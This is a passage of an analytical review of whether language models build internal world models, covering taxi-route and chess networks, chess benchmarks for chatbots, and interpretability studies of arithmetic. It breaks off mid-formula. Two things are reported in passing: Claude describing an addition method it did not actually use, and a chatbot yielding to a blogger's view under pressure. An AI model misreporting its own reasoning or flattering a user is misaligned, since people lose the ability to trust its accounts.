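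Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 rides from the random-walk network. They used real streets wherever a ride was valid and added a false street only when a ride could not continue otherwise. The map contains streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they randomly mislabelled turns in valid rides at the network's error rate. The map from these rides was much closer to the real one, and they concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

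The advantage of random walks may come partly from the amount of data, since the random-walk network trained on about 30 times as many rides as the first. Network size alone does not explain it, because the second network had as many weights as the random-walk network and did no better than the first. Training on random games also worked better in Othello, but again there were far more of them. Compression precision was 0.98 for the copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games and 0.00 for the copy trained on championship games.

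The scores also depend on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk network's compression precision in that comparison rose from 0.46 to 0.79, while its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or above. At 0.0001%, compression precision reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. The network failed at least one of the two tests at every one of these thresholds.

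Later work has also questioned the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the benchmark with six passes through the data, because performance had generally not levelled off after the single pass that Vafa and colleagues used. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression in networks trained to predict several tokens ahead. Some of the incoherence may therefore come from the training method rather than from sequence prediction itself.

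### A good map used badly

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a far better map in the random-walk network's activations than one would expect from its rides. They computed a characteristic vector for each intersection and used these vectors to read the taxi's position from the activations. At the best layer, this worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network also represents streets, they added an intersection's vector to the activations, gave the network a legal turn, and measured which intersection's vector grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This is evidence that the network represents transitions as well as states. Such evidence is harder to find in Othello-GPT.

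Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to interference. The network stores vectors for 4,516 intersections in activations with only 1,600 dimensions, and mostly in a small part of that space, so the vectors overlap (superposition). The overlap does little harm while the signal for the current intersection is strong. When the signal weakens, another intersection's vector can become more active and raise the probability of a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, so many mix-ups have no visible effect.

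The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such positions make up 0.1% of those reached in rides like the training ones, but 5.4% in rides like those used to draw the map. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 93.5% of the illegal turns into four kinds of failure. Removing the interfering activity reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. The control with mislabelled turns could not have revealed this, since it scattered errors at random.

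Their account also means that a network can get a low compression score even when it encodes that two routes end at the same intersection. In 146 pairs of such routes, the activations encoded the correct intersection after both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The network still encoded that the routes led to the same place, but the test counted its errors on the long continuation as a failure to do so.

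Beckmann and colleagues make a good case that this network fails mainly because it loses track of its position, not because its map is wrong. It is still unreliable, making an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides in their version of the detour test. It was also the best of the three original networks, so even if it has a faithful map, the networks that failed after a few detours may not have one.

### Opponents that look for errors

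Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, test for soundness and need no threshold. If W(s) is the set of valid continuations of a sequence s, and m(s) is the continuation that the network picks, then the network is sound when

m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every valid sequence s that can continue. A sound network may ignore many legal moves, as a strong chess player does, but it never makes an illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity chose this standard because theory rules out learning the complete set of valid sequences from examples in general, but does not rule out learning to be sound.

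A single counterexample proves that a network is not sound, so they searched for counterexamples in chess. They trained 24 networks with 86 million weights each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games in which the program Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal options. The other two each combined one of these with a linear probe trained to read the board, which also trained the network to make the board readable.

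On unfamiliar games, the networks trained on the largest random dataset or on either of the two large collections of purposeful games made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play Black in 1,000 games, starting from ten-move openings in its training data. White always made legal moves, chosen in one of five ways. The table shows how often White provoked an error from two networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction. Some figures for the Lichess network are approximate because they come from reported differences.

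| How White chose its move | 10 million random games | Lichess, familiar opening | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| The move the network considered most likely | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| The move the network considered least likely | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| The move that made the board probe most inaccurate | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
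| The move that gave an illegal reply the highest probability | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. The harder detours in the taxi experiment were made by choosing the move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. If this had been the only method used to search for errors, the Lichess network would have looked nearly sound. A search may therefore find no errors because of how it was done, even when the network is unsound.

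The Lichess network appeared much more robust than the one trained on random games until Balogh and Jelasity started its games with random openings. With the strongest opponent, the error rate rose from about 39% to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on purposeful games predicts a narrow range of sensible moves, which tends to lead the game back to familiar positions. But the random openings were longer than the original ones, so length may explain some of the rise.

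Two details make the figures look worse than they are. Balogh and Jelasity count a premature prediction that the game is over as an error, and such errors account for about half of the strongest opponent's successes against the network trained on 10 million random games. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because someone resigns, so a network trained on them has learned that games can stop at almost any point. The networks trained to spread their probability over all legal moves also failed abruptly once a game exceeded 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence against an abstract representation of the board, but it may have a simpler cause. Networks of this design learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for the later places were not trained.

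The main result does not depend on these cases. For most networks, most errors were illegal moves, and many of these involved pieces that could not move at all, for instance because another piece blocked them. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 networks of a different design, LLaMA, and the strongest opponent still forced an error from the Lichess version in 65.9% of games.

### Does the probed board determine the move?

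The opponent that targeted the probe was weak. Its moves as White did make the probe less accurate, but the network trained on 10 million random games made fewer errors against them than against random moves. This led Balogh and Jelasity to question whether chess networks use the board that a probe finds. Training the probe together with the Lichess network raised the probe's accuracy from 97% to almost 100%, but the strongest opponent still succeeded in about 35% of games, compared with 39% before.

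They also compared two gradients at each position: the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probe's error, and the direction that would most increase the error in predicting the next token. These were almost at right angles in all 24 networks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are also almost at right angles.

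If the network made illegal moves because it represented the board incorrectly, most of those moves should have been legal on the board the probe decoded. For the Lichess network, only 19.3% were. In the other cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule the move out, but the network still played it.

Interventions, by contrast, suggest that the networks use their representation of the board to choose moves. When Karvonen removed a piece from the board represented in his networks' activations, most of their moves fitted the altered board, and edits to Othello-GPT had a similar effect.

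The two sets of results may concern different stages of the computation. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whereas Karvonen probed every layer and could read the board most accurately at layer 12 of 16 in the larger network and layer 6 of 8 in the smaller. A network could use the board in the middle layers to work out its move, and the board might still be represented in the last layer without affecting anything. In that case, changing the last layer's board would not change the move, and making it easier to read would not make the move more reliable.

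A network can also use an accurate board and still apply the rules badly, which could explain errors involving blocked pieces or a king in check. The evidence from Balogh and Jelasity therefore counts against the idea that a readable board guarantees legal moves, but not against Karvonen's claim that the network uses one. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks during the games that produced errors would test that claim directly.

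### From orbits to forces

A model of the world should also help with new questions about the same world. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when a few examples fit many. The probe trains a network further on a small artificial task whose answers depend only on the state, examines its answers for new inputs, and repeats this for many such tasks. If the network generalises from the state, its answers should agree for inputs in the same state and often differ for inputs in different states. Unlike an ordinary probe, this does not require the researcher to guess how the network encodes the state.

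Their best-known test concerns planets. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of positions of planets and their sun. It predicted the orbits of unfamiliar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. With 1% of the true forces for our solar system as examples, the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

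Vafa and colleagues also trained the model on the forces in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched the model's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. None was Newton's, and three did not include distance. The program found the correct law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

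This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newtonian mechanics in a form it could readily apply to forces, but it may still have had a model of orbits. Kepler described the orbits accurately before Newton explained them, and a network trained to predict positions needs no more than Kepler's account. On Andreas's scale, it may have built an orrery rather than a gravitational simulation. The comparison was also uneven. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network hardly needed to represent it to predict positions, but the force is proportional to that mass, and the comparison model was given it. This may explain some of the error, but not why the distance is missing.

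When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network further to output the full board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal moves. In the tests with artificial tasks, the networks also tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same moves. Next-token training rewards a network for predicting legal moves, and many differences between boards don't affect which moves are legal until later in the game. Beckmann and colleagues similarly found that the taxi network's vectors for intersections with the same legal turns lie close together, though the intersections could still be told apart.

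### Is soundness too strict?

A chess network will rarely face an opponent that can read its probabilities and search for the move most likely to make it fail. Even experienced players make some illegal moves, so soundness is better understood as a standard of reliability than as a requirement for having a world model at all. The standard is possible to meet in principle, since a short program that implements the rules of chess meets it.

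The objection is weaker against the results as a whole, because many of the failures occurred without a hostile opponent. Random legal moves caused an error in two thirds of games against the network trained on 10 million random games. Balogh and Jelasity also had networks play both sides from a familiar opening. The Lichess network made an error in 42.7% of these games, counting false endings as errors, although 99.85% of its moves in the ordinary test were legal. Even without false endings, an error rate of 0.15% per move would produce an illegal move in about one game in ten if games lasted 70 moves and errors were independent.

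Real networks can also score well on the compression and distinction tests. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on both, and at least 96% of its games remained valid when Vafa and colleagues replaced up to half of its moves. Because these tests average over sampled positions, a network can score this well and still make the rare illegal moves found in this one. Next-token training can therefore produce a model that is almost always right, at least for a single game with plenty of varied data.

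None of these experiments gave human players or taxi drivers the same tests, so we don't know how people would do. A fair comparison would require them to follow a list of moves or turns without seeing the board or the street.

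## How well do general-purpose language models keep track of a chess game?

The networks in the experiments so far were trained only on moves or routes. Kreinin and Marcus were writing about chatbots, which are trained on text of every kind, including chess games. In *LLMs aren't world models*, Kreinin explains that he plays weak moves against a language model because the strong ones appear many times in the opening books it was trained on. One model he tried this on, a year or two before the essay, attempted to move a knight that wasn't there at about move 10. He argues that tracking the pieces' positions would only "very marginally" improve a network's predictions of the moves and commentary in chess games.

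Marcus explains why errors tend to come later in a game. The first moves of a well-known opening appear in many game records, so a model can continue them from statistics alone. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and memorised games cover very few of them. In one of his examples, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but made that move in an actual game. He also quotes the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and provoked illegal moves after only four and six moves.

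As with the specialised chess networks, a language model may make an illegal move because it misapplies a rule, even when it has tracked the board correctly. A chatbot may also choose a legal move but write it in a form that the referee program rejects. In another game that Marcus describes, o3 tried to capture a knight with a pinned pawn, which would have exposed its king. The pawn and knight were where the move required them to be, so o3 probably overlooked the pin.

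### Completing a game record

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played some of the best early chess by a general-purpose model. It is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives, and when given the record of an unfinished game, it continued with good moves. Chat models, which answer as one side of a conversation, played worse, including the newer GPT-4o. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight closed most of this gap by changing the prompt. GPT-4o played much better when the prompt included three examples of a game and a valid reply, or when it asked the model to repeat all the previous moves before adding its own.

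These prompts did not change GPT-4o's weights, so the model must already have had the ability, and the ordinary prompt failed to draw it out. A poor result in a chat is therefore only a lower limit on what a model can do. Similarly, Karvonen's chess networks played much worse after random opening moves until he edited their activations. Kreinin's weak moves may also have made his chatbot play worse, though that would not by itself explain a missing knight. Anyone can claim that a better prompt would fix a model's failure, so the claim is convincing only when someone has found such a prompt.

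Language models have trouble with more than remembering the moves. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested each model on 1,000 puzzles with the whole position written out. GPT-4o gave illegal answers to 12.7% of the puzzles, GPT-4 to 18.3% and Claude 3 Opus to 46.4%. These models had no earlier moves to keep track of, so they must have misread the position or misapplied the rules.

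### LLM Chess

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models in complete games. On each turn, a model can retrieve a picture of the board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move. It is not given the earlier moves. It loses if it gives three invalid replies to the same request or uses up ten exchanges without moving. A game ends after 100 moves by each side.

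The first opponent chose its moves at random. In Saplin's original 2024 version of the test, no language model won a game against it. In the 2025 paper, 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and 29 other models won 0.7%. Only o3, set to medium reasoning effort, won every game. Invalid replies or unfinished turns ended 24.4% of the reasoning models' games and 71.9% of the other models' games. None of GPT-4o's 30 games ended this way, but 90% were draws, and the average game lasted almost to the limit. It could choose legal moves from a list but could hardly ever checkmate an opponent that played at random.

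Kolasani and colleagues then matched the best models against Dragon, a chess program with adjustable strength, to estimate their Elo ratings. Elo ratings are defined so that a player rated R should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₀ − R)/400))

points per game against an opponent rated R₀, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A player 400 points stronger should therefore score about 0.91. The strongest model in these games, o3 at low effort, reached 758 on a scale tied to the website chess.com, slightly above the site's average player.

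The models could see the board whenever they asked, so a low rating here is not evidence that they forgot it. The format of the test had a large effect. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73.3% against the random opponent in the standard version, but 96.7% when the prompt contained the board and the legal moves and the model only had to choose one. Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. Each figure comes from 30 games, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Models at the time also played weakly when they didn't have to ask for information. Epoch AI (2025) put the position in the prompt and asked for the single best move, and in December 2025 every leading model found it in less than 40% of cases.

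### ChessBench

A benchmark from July 2026 seems to support Kreinin and Marcus more directly. The summary *ChessBench* (2026) gives the highest-rated model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, an Elo rating of 1149 and attributes the low ratings to models losing track of the board. The benchmark also scores "coherence", the share of individual moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the best coherence score, 0.915, which means that at most 8.5% of its games included an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810, which allows for illegal moves in up to 19% of its games.

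*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post on a York University website, says that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the summary and had at first disputed the blogger's view of chess. The chatbot's later agreement, given under pressure, is not further evidence for that view. The figures deserve more attention than the interpretation, but they are also second-hand because they come through the chatbot.

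The share of legal moves made by "Claude Opus" (no version number is given) rose from 8% to 73% when the model received a list of the legal moves. According to the summary, this confirms that the model lacks a representation of the board, although the trouble may lie in working out which moves are legal. Even with the list, the model gave an answer that was not on it 27% of the time. Copying a move from a list does not require knowing where any piece stands, so some of these failures must have another cause, such as the format of the answer.

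Illegal moves don't explain the low ratings either. If Gemini 3.1 Pro forfeited 19% of its games, spread evenly, and would otherwise have scored 50% against opponents of its own strength, its score would fall to about 40%, which is a drop of only about 70 Elo points. Without these forfeits, the model would still be far from a strong rating on that scale.

### One model with five ratings

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen reported much higher ratings in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026). As comparisons for Queen, their small language model connected to a chess network, they had three general-purpose models play 32 games each against eight computer opponents. On a scale tied to the website Lichess, GPT-5.6 Luna reached 1822, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730.

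Other leaderboards give ratings in between. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists one from April 2026 with separate ratings for "continuation" and "reasoning". *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* converts results against chess programs to the Lichess scale. All five tests in the table rated Gemini 3.1 Pro, so differences between models cannot explain the range of ratings.

| Source of the rating | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scale and conditions |
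|---|---|---|
| *ChessBench* | 1149 | The benchmark's own scale |
| LLM Chess, from Doroshenko | 1511 | Tied to chess.com; board and legal moves on request |
| AI Chess Leaderboard, from Doroshenko | 1869 | "Reasoning" category |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | 2178 | Lichess; position in the prompt; high reasoning effort |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | 2201 | Lichess; position in the prompt; high reasoning effort |

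Part of the difference comes from the rating scales. An Elo rating describes a player's results within one pool of opponents, and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns against comparing ratings from different pools. But the choice of pool is unlikely to account for a thousand points. The Lichess leaderboard estimates that Gemini's 2178 corresponds to about 2040 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which is about 140 points lower.

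Reasoning effort also affects how well a model plays. In the tests by Kolasani and colleagues, o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. They count a move as a blunder if it reduces the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The rating of 758 for o3 was also a low-effort result. At high effort, a model may write a lot before it moves. In *LLMs and path autonomy*, Sereda had GPT-5.5 play Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the models used up to around 25,000 tokens on a single move.

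Models have also improved. By April 2026, Gemini had the highest rating on LLM Chess at 1511, about twice o3's, and GPT-5 was second with 1087. These ratings come from the same benchmark, so the choice of rating pool cannot explain the rise, though effort settings may explain part of it.

The ratings are also imprecise. Games with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15 each, so Bhaskar and colleagues limited the number of games. By the formula above, a rating of 2071 corresponds to only about 7.5 points from these 32 games, and the standard margin of error is about plus or minus 180 rating points. The 130-point gap between Sol and Gemini could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 1149 and 2201 is too large for that.

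Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor o3 had to remember the game, so having to remember it does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is so much higher. Bhaskar and colleagues put the current and earlier positions in the prompt, and o3 could ask for the board on every turn. In Kreinin's conversation, by contrast, the chatbot had to work out the position from the moves. A rating above 2000 with the board in view shows that a model can read a position and plan from it, but not that it could have followed the game without the board.

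### Small error rates over a whole game

If a fraction p of a model's moves is legal and errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in a game where it makes n moves is

1 − pⁿ

| Legal moves | Games of 40 moves with at least one illegal move |
|---|---|
| 99% | 33% |
| 99.5% | 18% |
| 99.8% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 4% |
| 99.99% | 0.4% |

To keep the share of such games below 1%, a model would have to make fewer than one illegal move in about 4,000.

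The same calculation converts coherence scores into rates of legal moves. For games of 40 moves, GPT-5.4's score of 0.915 corresponds to about 99.8% legal moves, with an illegal move in about 8% of games. Gemini's 0.810 corresponds to about 99.5% legal moves. This is close to its 99.7% on the Lichess leaderboard, although the two sources' ratings of Gemini's playing strength differ by a thousand points.

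The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. A model that has a bishop on the wrong square may make several illegal moves in the same game, and errors would then affect fewer games than the formula predicts. The error rate may also rise during a game if the model has to reconstruct the board from a longer and longer list of moves. Forfeits also depend on the rules. If a player loses only after a second illegal move, a model with 99.8% legal moves would forfeit about 0.3% of its 40-move games instead of 8%.

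The newest models play legal moves at the same high rates, but they have been tested in very few games. The Lichess leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, at 2243, with 99.8% legal moves in 13 games at medium effort. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, is rated 2124 and made no illegal moves in six games at high effort. Six games are too few to show that a model always plays legal moves, since a model with a 99.8% rate would complete six games of 40 moves without an error about 62% of the time. The ratings also do not show clear progress over Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the margins of error overlap widely.

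### Reading the board and remembering it

There is much less evidence on how well models follow a game from the moves alone. The strong play of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is some evidence, because a game record does not show the position. Gemini 3 Pro's leading "continuation" rating of 1810 on the AI Chess Leaderboard is also evidence if "continuation" means completing such a record, as the name suggests. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* describes one game against each of the major models of its time. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and DeepSeek R1 completed a game without hallucinating, and DeepSeek R1 was checkmated early. o3's success contrasts with the illegal moves that Acher provoked, but with single games either result could be luck. In a tournament between language models in August 2025, most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, although The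 Spectator called the quality of play "woeful".

Bhaskar and colleagues tested this more directly in one respect, by asking each model to predict how the game would continue with best play. To do this, a model has to follow the board through several moves without seeing it. In 1,000 ordinary positions, GPT-5.6 Sol's first move avoided a serious mistake 86.8% of the time, but its whole line did so only 61.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 89.0% and 63.0%. The drop does not directly measure how well the models track the board, because a line can also fail through poor judgement, and a longer line has more chances to go wrong.

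Kreinin and Marcus described a real weakness of the chatbots they used, but their description no longer fits the strongest models of 2026 well. A model that makes legal moves 99.7% of the time and plays at a rating of about 2200 must identify the pieces and apply the rules correctly in nearly every position. Kreinin also predicted that language models would never manage large code bases on their own, because they cannot even track chess pieces, but chess is now weak evidence for that prediction.

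The chess results are therefore stronger evidence that general-purpose models represent the game imperfectly than that they represent it internally. Nobody examined activations in these tests. A reasoning model can write the position down and read it back, so its legal moves don't show that it represents the board in its activations, as Karvonen's networks do. A better test would be to give the model only the moves, forbid written working and ask for the position at intervals. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes a suitable way to score the answers. It compares the legal moves in the model's position with those in the true one, because a misplaced piece may change the game completely or hardly at all.

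## What do language models hold of arithmetic and mathematics?

Arithmetic is a simpler world than chess. Two numbers and an operation determine the answer, regardless of any earlier text, and anyone can check it. Researchers have also traced how general-purpose language models do arithmetic internally, which the chess tests above did not cover. They have found an exact method in one small network and a mix of precise and approximate calculation in larger ones.

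### Adding by rotating angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an almost complete account of a one-layer transformer that uses an exact method to add modulo 113. The network reads two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives their sum, less 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A clock does the same with 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

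The group trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. At first the network only memorised the training pairs and got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The trained network turns each number a into an angle wa and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is the number of full turns that 113 units make. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine for the sum:

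cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This network uses five values of k, one of which is 14. With k = 14, each unit is a turn of about 44.6°. The number 100 lands at 140.2° and the number 20 at 172.0°, so the identities give

cos: (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139) = 0.67

sin: (0.640)(−0.990) + (−0.768)(0.139) = −0.74

These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, the angle for 7. It is also the angle for 120, because 113 units make exactly 14 full turns. The network therefore never has to check whether the total has passed 113.

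It then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For example, when the correct answer is 7 and k = 14, the wrong answer 15 is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998. The other values of k separate the two answers.

| k | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 |
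| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 |
| Total, if all five count equally | 5.000 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. When they kept only those five in the network's output scores, the average prediction error fell by 70%, so the rest was noise. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple formula involving a single frequency.

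Othello-GPT appears to need many separate rules for different squares, whereas this network uses one short procedure for every sum. Training on sequences or sums can therefore produce an exact method. But the task involves only 113 numbers and one operation. With so little training data, the network grokked only when training also penalised large weights or discouraged memorisation in a similar way.

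### Two paths to 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined addition in the company's commercial chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They broke the model's activations down into features, recurring patterns that they could label by the inputs that trigger them. They then graphed which features strengthen which others. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main parallel paths.

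| | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | add a number near 57 | add a number that ends in 9 |
| Combination | about 36 plus about 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The size path can be fairly crude because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer. The last-digit path has to be exact, and it uses features that work like entries in an addition table for single digits, much as people remember that 6 + 9 makes 15.

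Neither path carries a 1, but when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the calculation for that version of the question too and found the same features. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the explanation doesn't match the calculation because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method for adding came from the adjustments to its weights. A chatbot's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it computes, and a bad explanation does not prove that the calculation behind it is bad.

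The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helps the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model thus uses the same piece of arithmetic for plain sums and for dates. But the graphs describe individual prompts in simplified form, so they cannot show how reliable the method is across all sums.

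### A helix or a set of heuristics?

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, and outside researchers have mostly studied smaller open models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a weighted combination of nine quantities closely fits the activations for a number a:

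a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity increases with the number. The pair with T = 10 goes round a circle once every ten numbers, so it encodes the last digit, and the pair with T = 2 separates odd from even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, which gives the account its name.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and then inserted the fitted helix for the original number into the activations. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete original activations and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses for addition. It does less well for multiplication by 1.5, where it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the complete activations. A general-purpose compression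 with as many dimensions raised it by 6.65, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add by rotation, as the small network does. In GPT-J, attention layers copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The evidence for the first and last steps is good, but they could not isolate the middle step, where the trigonometric identities should appear. The helix for the sum also had a smaller effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. They add that even one-layer networks trained on modular addition sometimes use a different method, called the Pizza algorithm.

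*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024), an earlier study of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It examined individual neurons and found a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama3-8B activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer.

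The group found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for accurate arithmetic, and matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen only by which rules apply to a given problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero. The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong.

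The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe how the activations encode numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that use this encoding. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can use the circle with T = 10, and a neuron that responds to a range can use the slowly changing quantities. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall with the same periods as the helix. Claude's two paths fit both descriptions, since one estimates a range and the other determines the last digit.

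Researchers still disagree over whether the neurons follow a common plan. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as only part of a mixture of many unrelated rules. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a newer version of the same Llama model, gives some support to a common plan. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could find the answer by moving round it.

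Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving part of the activations from one question to another. When they moved the part that encodes the sum in "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model answered February. In the other direction, the activations from the August question made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes with 114. The addition depends on the same 28 neurons for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer. These neurons fall into separate groups, and each group computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

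An organised set of 28 neurons that works across four subjects is closer to an algorithm than to a set of unrelated rules, even if each neuron may look like a heuristic by itself. The result covers only addition of fairly small numbers and doesn't contradict what Nikankin and colleagues found for the other operations. Feucht and colleagues also had to amplify these periodic features tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model affect the answers too.

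Language models don't all have to add in the same way. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the number representations of every model examined have periodic structure, but whether they also have a clean geometry that a linear probe can separate depends on the training data, the architecture, the training procedure and how the model divides numbers into tokens. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier studies of Llama models that separate summing columns from handling carries, which is closer to the schoolbook method than Claude's two paths are.

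### Why long sums go wrong

Longer numbers make carrying harder to avoid. A language model writes a number from left to right, so it needs to know the carry into the first digit before it has written any of the digits to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 problems that each add three ten-digit numbers. They found that the model's activations vary smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential:

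Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

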